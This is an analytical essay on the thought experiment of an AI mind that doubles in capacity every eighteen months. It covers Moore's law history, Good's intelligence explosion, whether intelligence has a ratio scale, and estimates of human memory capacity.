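# Thought experiments in which intelligence doubles on a fixed schedule, and what they show about AI takeoff

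## The argument, its arithmetic and its assumptions

The doubling-mind argument is a thought experiment about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In it, a machine mind starts well below human level and its capacity doubles every eighteen months. Within about twenty years, the machine passes any human being in memory, knowledge and speed. Eighteen months after it reaches human level, it has twice the human capacity, and after another three years it has eight times the human capacity.

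The argument has many wordings, none of them standard. It interests those who work on AI safety because, if its conclusion is right, people would have little time between machines that look harmless and machines that nobody can outthink.

The argument combines correct arithmetic about compound growth with the claim that some capacity of a mind grows in this way for long enough, and that memory, knowledge and speed improve with it. A reader who finds the arithmetic sound can easily accept the claim about minds without checking it separately.

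### Doubling on a fixed schedule

The doubling time, D for short, is the time a quantity takes to double. If D stays constant, the quantity grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. (In everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "fast". It need not be: savings at 2 percent interest also grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years.)

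If capacity doubles every D years, a mind that starts at level S has a capacity of S × 2^(t/D) after t years. With D at eighteen months, capacity grows by a factor of about 1.59 a year. The last column of this table is for a mind that starts at one-thousandth of human level.

| Years | Doublings | Multiple of starting capacity | Share of human level, from a start of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
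| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 6.7 | about 100 | about 0.1 |
| 15 | 10 | 1,024 | about 1 |
| 20 | 13.3 | about 10,300 | about 10 |
| 30 | 20 | about 1,050,000 | about 1,050 |

Much of the argument's appeal comes from that last column. After ten years, the mind still has only a tenth of human capacity, and an observer could reasonably call the project a failure. At the same growth rate, it matches human capacity five years later and has ten times as much five years after that.

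To find the date of the crossing, set the capacity equal to the human level H and solve for t:

t = D × log2(H / S)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings between the starting level and the human one. A thousandfold gap takes 9.97 doublings, or about 15 years at eighteen months each. A ten-thousandfold gap takes about 20 years, so the "within twenty years" version holds only for gaps up to roughly that size. A mind that starts at one-millionth of human level needs about 30 years.

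If the estimate of the human level, H, is too low by a factor of ten, correcting it adds log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings, and the crossing comes 5 years later than predicted. If the estimate is too high by the same factor, the crossing comes 5 years early. Errors in S have the opposite effect. The formula therefore gives a fairly steady date even without an accurate figure for the human brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reckoned that raising his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold would delay human-equivalent hardware by only three to five years.

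An error in D changes the wait proportionally, because D multiplies the whole expression. If D is twenty-four months instead of eighteen, the thousandfold gap takes 20 years instead of 15. This error of a third in the doubling time shifts the wait by 5 years, as much as a tenfold error in the human level, H. Over a millionfold gap, the same error in D adds 10 years, while the tenfold error in H still shifts the wait by 5.

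The formula also takes for granted that D holds still. Let each doubling take 10 percent longer than the one before, starting from eighteen months. Ten doublings then take about 24 years and twenty take about 86, where the fixed schedule gives 15 and 30. Observers would struggle to tell the two schedules apart early on, since after three doublings the slower one runs less than six months late. (A doubling time that shrinks has the opposite effect, and can bring the crossing much closer.)

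The argument therefore seems stronger than it is. People naturally object that nobody knows how much a brain can do, but a different estimate of the brain's capacity barely changes the date. The date depends heavily on the doubling time, which people are less inclined to question.

### Moore's law and the eighteen months

The figure of eighteen months comes from the computer-chip industry, and its basis there is rather weak. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points. Each point showed the number of components per integrated circuit that gave the lowest cost per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, that number doubled every twelve months on Moore's line, and he extended the line ten years to predict 65,000 components per chip in 1975. The engineer Carver Mead later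 named the trend Moore's law.

At the end of the ten years, Moore (1975) broke the growth down into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Under the annual doubling law, components per chip should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which multiply to 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which largely meant that engineers wasted less space on the chip. He thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, and he expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

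The pace slowed immediately. Moore (2006) explained in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had counted on a new type of memory chip to sustain the old pace for a few more years, but that the chip proved useless as memory because stray radiation erased its contents. Several separate trends had produced the smooth line on the graph, and one of them had ended.

Neither of Moore's figures is eighteen months. Gibbs, in *Gordon E. Moore*, published an interview from September 1997 in which Moore went over the one-year and two-year versions and added, "I never said 18 months". The credit usually goes to David House, an Intel executive, though accounts differ on what House meant. Google's *Moore’s Law, Part 1* (2013), quoting Wikipedia, has him predicting a doubling in chip performance, the joint effect of more transistors and faster ones. eWeek, in its report of a keynote speech by Moore, has him predicting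 a doubling in the number of transistors. The performance reading makes better sense. If the number of transistors doubles every two years and each transistor also gets faster, performance will double in less than two years, and both figures can be right. (The eWeek report also moves Moore's 1975 revision to 1985, which does not inspire confidence.)

In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Processor speed in his data improved by about 30 percent a year, well short of the 59 percent that an eighteen-month doubling requires. He argues more broadly that people revised Moore's law as the industry changed, which made a series of different laws look like one accurate prediction.

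For the thought experiment these differences matter, since each candidate for D gives its own waiting time.

| What doubles | D | Wait to close a thousandfold gap | Wait to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965 projection | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| Chip performance, popular figure | 18 months | 15 years | 30 years |
| Components per chip, 1975 revision | 24 months | 20 years | 40 years |
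| Memory-chip density, as Mollick measured it | 26 months | 22 years | 43 years |

All four rows describe chips. Somebody had to carry the number across from chips to minds.

### Early versions of the doubling mind

It is unclear who did so first, as no original text for the eighteen-month mind has been found, and versions older than the ones below may well exist. The nearest early statement comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2001. The German magazine *Focus* had asked him whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race would be the more probable successor to mankind. *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) reprinted the answer as Hawking supplied it. He wrote that genetic engineering would be slow, because one has to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, but that "computers double their speed and memories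 every 18 months". He saw a real danger that computers would develop intelligence and take over, and he urged direct connections between brains and computers. Highfield (2001) printed nearly the same words in the *Daily Telegraph* that October.

The pairing of 18 years with 18 months is effective because a computer that doubles every 18 months doubles twelve times, a factor of 4,096, while one engineered generation grows up. But Hawking's doubling applied to speed and memory, which engineers can measure. He mentioned intelligence in his next sentence, as a danger, without giving a rate or date.

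*Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a news report of 1 September, quotes Hawking as saying, "In contrast with our intellect, computers double their performance every 18 months". The answer that Hawking supplied does not contain the words about intellect. Angelica thought that something had been lost in translation from English to German and back, though her complaint was about a different distortion, in which newspapers had him recommending genetic modification as the way to keep ahead of machines. The direct comparison between a doubling computer and a static human intellect, which is central to the thought experiment, seems to come partly from the translation.

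Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on accelerating technology, replied within days of the press reports in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). He agreed that Hawking was "essentially on target" about the acceleration of machine intelligence, but held that growth in computation was only part of the cause and that progress in reverse engineering the brain mattered too. Hawking later repeated the comparison to the *Financial Times*, this time citing Moore's law by name, and raised a separate worry about AI that could design improvements to itself (Oxford Martin School, *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*).

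### Intelligence explosion and takeoff

That worry is much older and doesn't depend on a doubling time. It goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which writers commonly date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

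Good's argument and the doubling-mind argument both end with machines far ahead of people. The doubling-mind argument assumes a fixed schedule, while in Good's the pace depends on the machine's own ability. This feedback loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its more capable successor, which helps to build the next. Good's definition gives no dates, and one cycle might take a week or a decade.

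The two accounts differ most clearly at human level. On a fixed schedule, the doubling time stays the same there, so the mind takes five years to climb from a tenth of human capacity to human level and five more to reach ten times human capacity. On Good's account, progress speeds up once the machine passes human level, because it is then a better engineer than humans are.

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Takeoff ends in superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. "Fairly rapidly" is vague. The fixed schedule gives a specific figure of fifteen years from human level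 to a thousand times human level, but it does so suspiciously easily, and the figure is only useful if "a thousand times human level" has a meaning.

### Six assumptions

The conclusion follows from the arithmetic only if six assumptions are true. Some of these, if false, would only change the crossing date, while others would leave no date to calculate.

1. Capacity is one quantity, and it can double. The formula divides a human level by a starting level. The division makes sense for length or for seconds, where zero means none at all and "twice as much" has a definite meaning. Whether it makes sense for intelligence is an open question, and a tenfold error in H is a coherent idea only if H is a number in the first place.

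2. Memory, knowledge and speed all rise with that quantity. Hawking mentioned speed and memory, which both come with better hardware. Knowledge does not come that way, since a disk with twice the space holds no extra facts until somebody discovers them and writes them down. If the three start at different distances from the human level, or grow at different rates, the argument has three crossing dates, and only the last of them counts as passing a human in all three.

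3. The schedule persists. Twenty years requires more than thirteen doublings in a row without a slip. Moore's first schedule lasted about ten years, and then the doubling time itself doubled. He later used his own 1975 paper as a warning against extrapolating exponentials. In it he had remarked that silicon wafers were growing about as fast as the chips on them and could be expected to go on growing, and a colleague pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by the year 2000. When Moore told the story, the industry was using wafers of 300 millimetres, just under 12 inches.

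4. Performance rises in proportion to capacity. With a thousand times the computing power, a machine might do the same work a thousand times sooner. It might also make no headway on the problems that defeated it before. Nothing in the table of doublings decides between these cases, because the table counts what goes into the mind and the conclusion is about what comes out.

5. The mind's own work does not alter the schedule. Good's argument contradicts this one outright, and it gets stranger the longer the thought experiment runs. A mind with a thousand times human capacity still needs eighteen months for its next doubling, just as it did when it was barely capable of anything. If it can help with the work, the doubling time may shrink. Human engineers have already bent a schedule of this kind with no machine genius to help them: once chip firms recognised that a new manufacturing process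 was arriving every three years, Moore recalled, they began bringing one in every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

6. Nothing outside the mind limits it. Chips improved on schedule because people kept paying more to make it happen. Moore told Gibbs that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, up from about $1.9 billion the year before, and that steps engineers had once taken "relatively casually" now needed teams of PhDs. A doubling mind would presumably face bills of its own, for chips and electricity at the least, and it might have to wait for the results of experiments that no amount of thinking can hurry. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* defends Good's vision as quite plausible, but it also relays the doubts of the futurist Anders Sandberg. He had come away from a workshop on intelligence explosions struck by how confident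 some participants were about the speed of recursive self-improvement, and he drew up a list of factors that might hold it back.

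## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can double

The doubling formula works only if capacity is measured on a scale where ratios are meaningful, and most measures of mental ability use other kinds of scale.

### Scales and what they permit

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in fourth place finished behind the runner in second, but she did not necessarily take twice as long. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has equal steps but no true zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, has equal steps and a true zero. Converting metres to feet changes the numbers but not their ratios, so a plank that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

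"Twice as intelligent" and "doubling time" are meaningful only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so it is compatible with any growth curve. Suppose that a firm releases a machine every eighteen months and that everyone agrees each is better than the last. One observer could number the machines 1, 2, 4, 8 and report a doubling every eighteen months, while another could number them 1, 2, 3, 4 and report steady progress, because both numberings preserve the order.

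The intelligence quotient, or IQ, also comes from ranks. The makers of a test give it to a large sample of people, rank the scores within each age group, and map the ranks onto a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Somebody who outscores 84 percent of the age group gets 115, and somebody who outscores about 98 percent gets 130. An IQ of 200 would be 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one person in 76 billion would score that high, so no sample of living people would be large enough to determine what performance corresponds to it. An IQ of 0 would not mean an absence of intelligence, since it is as far below the mean as 200 is above it. If the makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the scores of 100 and 200 would become 500 and 1,167, and the "doubling" would become a factor of 2.33.

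(Early testers did compute a ratio. They divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. But that is a ratio of ages, and it makes little sense for adults.)

IQ is also poorly suited to tracking a growing mind because it only compares people with each other. If everyone answered more questions correctly next year, rescoring the test against a new sample would reset the average to 100. It is also doubtful what an IQ score means for a machine. Current language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't mistake this for human-level general intelligence. They argue that the puzzles in these tests at best correlate with some wider ability in humans.

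### Chess strength on three scales

In chess, the numbers have a definite meaning. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the game to illustrate a problem with measuring AI progress in general. Chess players know their strength as an Elo rating, which is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, each player has a strength s, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The usual Elo rating is then

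R = 400 × log10(s) + a constant

Doubling any player's strength s adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120, Elo points. The table shows a chess program that starts equal to a fixed opponent and keeps doubling its strength, ignoring draws.

| Doublings | Strength relative to opponent | Elo lead | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 241 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 361 | 89% |
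| 10 | 1,024 | 1,204 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is exponential in the second column and linear in the third, and it levels off just below 100 percent in the fourth, although all three columns are based on the same games. Ord complains that papers report "only linear" improvement in chess, in contrast to other fields, when they could as easily have reported exponential improvement. He finds it unclear which description is better.

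"Twice as good at chess" is just as ambiguous. A program that wins two games in three against a player rated 2,800 is twice as strong in one sense, but its rating is only about 2,920, which is probably not what people imagine when they hear "double the human level". A program with twice the rating, 5,600, would be favored over the same player by ten million to one.

The crossing date, however, is the same on both scales. A thousandfold gap in strength is 1,200 Elo points, and a program that gains 120 points every eighteen months closes it in 15 years, which matches the doubling formula's result. So a forecaster can predict when a machine will overtake people using any scale on which progress has been regular, provided there is some reason to expect the regularity to last. A ratio scale becomes essential only for claims about what follows the crossing, such as the claim that the machine will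 have eight times human capacity four and a half years later.

### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

People agree on what to measure in chess, but Ord sees two separate problems with measuring intelligence. One is the familiar problem that nobody agrees on what to measure. The other, which has been neglected, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide how to assign numbers to that ranking.

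He works this out with growth equations. Let A be some measure of intelligence that grows in proportion to its own size:

dA/dt = kA

This gives exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. Now let somebody else measure the same systems by B = log(A). Then

dB/dt = k

and B grows in a straight line. Other changes of scale keep the exponential but alter its schedule. If A doubles every eighteen months, the square of A doubles every nine months and the square root of A every three years. For an ability without a natural unit, then, the eighteen months describe the choice of scale as much as the machine.

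Whether growth is super-exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter, also depends on the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes any exponential, but its logarithm grows only as 0.05t², which is slower than exponential. Two observers with identical data could therefore disagree about whether AI progress was super-exponential if one used A and the other used its logarithm.

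Some growth models reach infinity after a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. This conclusion does carry over from A to log(A), because if A goes to infinity, log(A) does too, at the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth in either implies unbounded growth in the other, and he shows that the threshold for a singularity is in roughly the same place for all similar measures.

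Measures that are not similar can disagree about whether a system's progress becomes infinite. Suppose that engineers record how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. As its mistakes become rarer, that time can rise to infinity by a certain day, while the percentage of tasks the system gets right only reaches 100 percent on the same day. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from black hole physics for a singularity that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured.

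This robustness does little to help the argument about a doubling mind, because exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, on the original scale or on its logarithm, and the argument never claimed that it would. The result would also be very hard to use in practice. Ord himself points out that data from a finite stretch of growth can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

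### Whether minds fall on one line

All of this assumes that people could agree on how to rank systems by intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they note that the number of possible goals and environments is vast. To get a single score, somebody has to sort these into types, weight each type and add up the results. If Model X then gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives it a very different score. They add that without a ranking, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

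A toy example shows how much an overall intelligence score depends on the weights given to its components. Suppose a machine scores 90 at arithmetic and 20 at recognising objects, while a person scores 30 and 80. With equal weights they tie at 55, and any change in the weights puts one ahead. The weights also affect the growth rate. If the machine's arithmetic score doubles and its object recognition score stays the same, its overall score rises by 82 percent under equal weights, but by only 33 percent if arithmetic counts for a tenth of the total. After enough doublings, arithmetic dominates the overall score under either weighting, and that score roughly doubles on schedule even though the machine's object recognition has not improved.

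One could avoid the arbitrariness if a single underlying ability drove performance on all tasks. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists call the common factor g. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that g is a single, real thing. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others in combinations that no human shows, so one brilliant result or absurd mistake is weak evidence of how well an AI will do on other tasks.

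The writer Kevin Kelly put the objection more bluntly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. Kelly doubts that anyone could rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

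If a machine beats a person at every task on a list, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted, so nobody has to defend a particular weighting. The doubling-mind argument is meant to reach roughly this conclusion, since in it the machine passes people in memory, knowledge and speed together, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers practically every field. Kelly objects that no single machine will ever manage this. Engineers always face trade-offs, he says, and after two centuries of industry no one machine can match an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. But these are predictions about what engineers will build, and a sufficiently good machine would refute them. Even that machine would be ahead by a different factor on each task, so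 its lead on every task would not establish an overall factor.

Kelly also claims that there is no evidence of intelligence growing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it", and that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years or even every ten. This is odd, because he has already argued that no such measure exists, and denying that intelligence has doubled requires a ratio scale just as much as asserting it does. In chess, the odds of winning provide the kind of measure he says he could not find, though only for that one game.

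Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential AI. Kurzweil replied that intelligence rises by levels, and that each additional level takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms. Exponential effort therefore adds levels at a steady pace, which Kelly took to be nearly the opposite of an intelligence explosion. This is the same as the Elo relation, with levels in place of rating points. Kurzweil kept his forecast of 2029 because steady progress through a fixed number of levels also gives a date.

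### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

A different objection is that the argument uses the wrong measure of intelligence. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, without the system having to cope with anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. By this definition, if two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

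"On the Measure of Intelligence" by François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By this definition, a machine that doubles its skill by consuming ten times as much data has probably become less intelligent. Doubling can be measured on a single game. If a machine needs 1,000 practice games to reach a given standard and its successor needs 500, learning efficiency on that game has doubled, and the ratio is meaningful because a count of games has a true zero. Comparing machines across several games is harder, because Chollet's formal definition assigns a value to skill at each task, and he says this value is subjective.

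François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups alike, so tests of them would show a general factor of fitness, but that factor would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. In his view, human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

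Chollet still allows that machines could have more than human intelligence, either by learning more efficiently than people over the human range of tasks or by covering a broader range. But he rejects a single absolute scale for all minds, and he doesn't claim to have the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a response in question-and-answer form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at learning but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

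### A formal measure for every mind

The absolute scale that Chollet had in mind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any world a computer could simulate. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over all environments, and each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight.

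This measure meets several of the objections. Its weights follow a rule rather than someone's judgment, every agent gets a score, and a score of zero means that the agent earns no reward in any environment. Specialists score poorly. For example, IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

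The score can't keep doubling, because rewards of at most 1 and weights that add up to at most 1 prevent any agent from scoring above 1. A theoretical perfect agent called AIXI sets the upper limit. An agent that starts at 0.001 can double its score nine times, which would take thirteen and a half years at eighteen months each, but a tenth doubling would take it past 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes as natural a convention under which an agent that acts at random scores one half, so by that measure a perfect agent is at most twice as intelligent as a random one.

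*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Two agents could get nearly the same score even if their abilities in more complex environments differed enormously.

K also depends on the computer, real or imagined, that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference computer could change which of two agents comes out ahead, but they expected the choice between simple ones to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly it can go. Pick any behaviour that a program can carry out, such as always pressing the same button. Now imagine a world that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to this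 behaviour and pays nothing ever again once it deviates. Some choices of reference computer give such worlds most of the weight, and the button-presser then scores close to the maximum, while the original AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. Their examples are deliberately perverse, and a sensible choice of computer might well give sensible scores, but they knew of no principled way to make that choice. (Hutter helped to write both papers, so this is not the verdict of an unsympathetic outsider.)

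No one can calculate the score, because K is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the formula as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score very well on it, since so much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses. The crossing formula needs a value for the human level, H, which this measure has not yet provided.

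### Doubling something else

A defender of the argument can replace "intelligence" with a quantity that engineers already measure, such as operations per second, stored bits or hours of work. This helps because these quantities are measured on ratio scales, so claims about their doubling times are either true or false. But the defender must then show how the chosen quantity relates to the mind's abilities, and that relationship differs from case to case.

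One objection to measuring intelligence in operations per second is that a faster mind may only fail faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the critic Walsh's example of a dog that will never beat a decent human at chess, however much its thinking is sped up. The example is a good objection to the claim that doubling speed will bring a machine up to human level. It is weaker once a machine already thinks as well as a person, because doubling its speed then lets it do two years of thinking in one. Ord raises a related doubt about computing power. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers can be checked, so even unlimited computing power might not bring success in fields without a clean procedure for grading answers.

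Doubling a machine's memory every eighteen months does not by itself make the machine more intelligent. Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 definition that equated intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the possession of it, and ask whether a library would then count as intelligent. They answer that information nobody can use is better described as data.

Task length comes closest to what the argument is about, because it measures results. The research organisation METR estimates a time horizon for AI systems, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Length here is the time a skilled human would take. Hours have a true zero, so this quantity can have a doubling time. But a two-day task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a one-day task, and a system that can do it isn't necessarily twice as capable. Ord groups the time horizon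 with the average time between mistakes, which can go to infinity as reliability rises to its limit of 100 percent. An infinite horizon would show that a system never failed at the kinds of computer work in METR's test. Such a system might still learn from experience much less efficiently than a person, and another system might solve far harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

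## Human memory, knowledge and speed compared with machines

In the doubling-mind argument, the machine passes people in memory, knowledge and speed. Memory and speed can be measured in bits and seconds, which have a true zero, so the crossing formula needs only a human level, H, for each. But published estimates of human memory range from about a billion bits to a hundred billion billion, and the crossing date depends on which estimate the argument uses.

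### What people remember

The low figure comes from memory experiments. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, looked at what people could show they had retained, rather than how the brain stores it. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often multiple-choice, on which even a vague memory helps. In many of the experiments a second group took the test without seeing the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided by the study time. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) The result was close to two bits a second, whatever the material.

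Seventy years of sixteen-hour days at that rate come to about 3 billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes another of Landauer's methods, which assumes that the mind files each picture under a random string of bits. If the strings are short, a new picture will often share its string with an old one, and people will "recognise" things they have never seen. The rate of these mistakes therefore indicates how long the strings would have to be, and Landauer's range was 10 to 14 bits per item. His methods all gave totals of around 10^9 bits. Merkle considers this accurate to within a factor of ten at best. It also excludes skills such as riding a bicycle, because Landauer didn't measure how many bits it takes to learn them.

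Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for language alone. They assumed that an adult knows about 40,000 words and idioms and that each meaning takes about 300 bits to specify. Adding sounds, spellings and grammar brought the total to 12.5 million bits, with fewer than a thousand for grammar. Their lower and upper bounds are 0.8 million and 40 million bits. Using Landauer's estimate of total memory, a native language would be about 1 percent of everything a person remembers. That seems low for something people use all day, but either estimate could be several times too high or too low.

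### What synapses could hold

The higher figures are based on the brain's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, so an estimate of its total capacity requires the number of synapses and the number of distinguishable strengths each can take.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to estimate how many distinct strengths a synapse can have. Occasionally one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of a receiving neuron. Both synapses have received the same history of signals, so if experience sets strength precisely, they should match. The researchers searched electron-microscope reconstructions of tissue from the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new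 memories, of three rats. They found 20 such pairs and set aside three that belonged to one unusual triple contact. In the remaining 17 pairs, the knobs on the receiving side, whose size tracks the strength of the synapse, were nearly identical, with a typical scatter within a pair of 8 percent of the average volume.

The largest knob in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With 8 percent scatter, one knob has to be about 17 percent larger than another for an ideal observer to tell them apart 69 percent of the time. A 60-fold range contains about 26 such steps, so each synapse could store log2(26), or about 4.7, bits. A stricter cutoff of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of cutoff hardly matters. The bigger uncertainty is whether 17 pairs of synapses from one part of the rat brain are typical of human synapses.

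In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiplied 5 bits per synapse by 10^14 synapses to estimate the brain's storage capacity at 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the textbook range for the number of synapses as 10^14 to 10^15, which could raise the total tenfold. The highest estimate, 10^20 bits, comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who included every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

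Zheng and Meister regard their 50-terabyte figure as a vast overestimate, and they calculated a much lower limit from the information the brain can get from genes and experience. The genome has about 3 billion bases at two bits each, so it could supply only 0.8 gigabytes even if every base helped to wire the brain. They estimate that people can take in and memorise at most about 10 bits a second. A person who did this day and night for 100 years would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, a little under 4 gigabytes.

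| What the estimate counts | Bits | Years to reach it from 10^9 bits, at D = 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| What people retain in memory tests (Landauer) | 10^9 | 0 |
| A century of non-stop memorising (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10^10 | 7 |
| Synapses in the cortex (early estimate) | 10^13 | 20 |
| Synapses in the whole brain, at 5 bits each (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10^14 | 28 |
| Nerve impulses in a lifetime (von Neumann) | 10^20 | 55 |

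Landauer's figure and the whole-brain synapse count differ by a factor of 500,000, so using one rather than the other for H moves the crossing date by 28 years. The argument had looked robust because a tenfold error in H moves the date by only 5 years.

The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. The synapse-based estimate is the number of bits needed to record the strength of every synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to the synapses could read out that much. A brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its own neurons, and it may spread each memory over many synapses to make retrieval reliable. Landauer speculated that people recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for storage. If he was right, a machine with only 10^9 bits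 might store what a person knows without being able to use it in the same way.

Some of the gap may also be learning that memory tests don't detect, though Zheng and Meister doubt that there is much of it. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual systems adapted to seeing orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. But Zheng and Meister rule out other kinds of unconscious learning mainly because nobody has proposed a convincing one, so their upper limit is less certain than the calculation makes it seem.

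### What machines store

Landauer's figure of 10^9 bits is about 125 megabytes, and machines could store more than that before he published it. Some mainframe disk drives of the 1970s held 200 megabytes or more, and a compact disc of the 1980s held about 650. Today a few large hard disks together hold 50 terabytes, so an ordinary buyer can also match the synapse count. The nerve-impulse figure is still more than such a buyer could store, but it measures signals sent between neurons, most of which the brain never stores.

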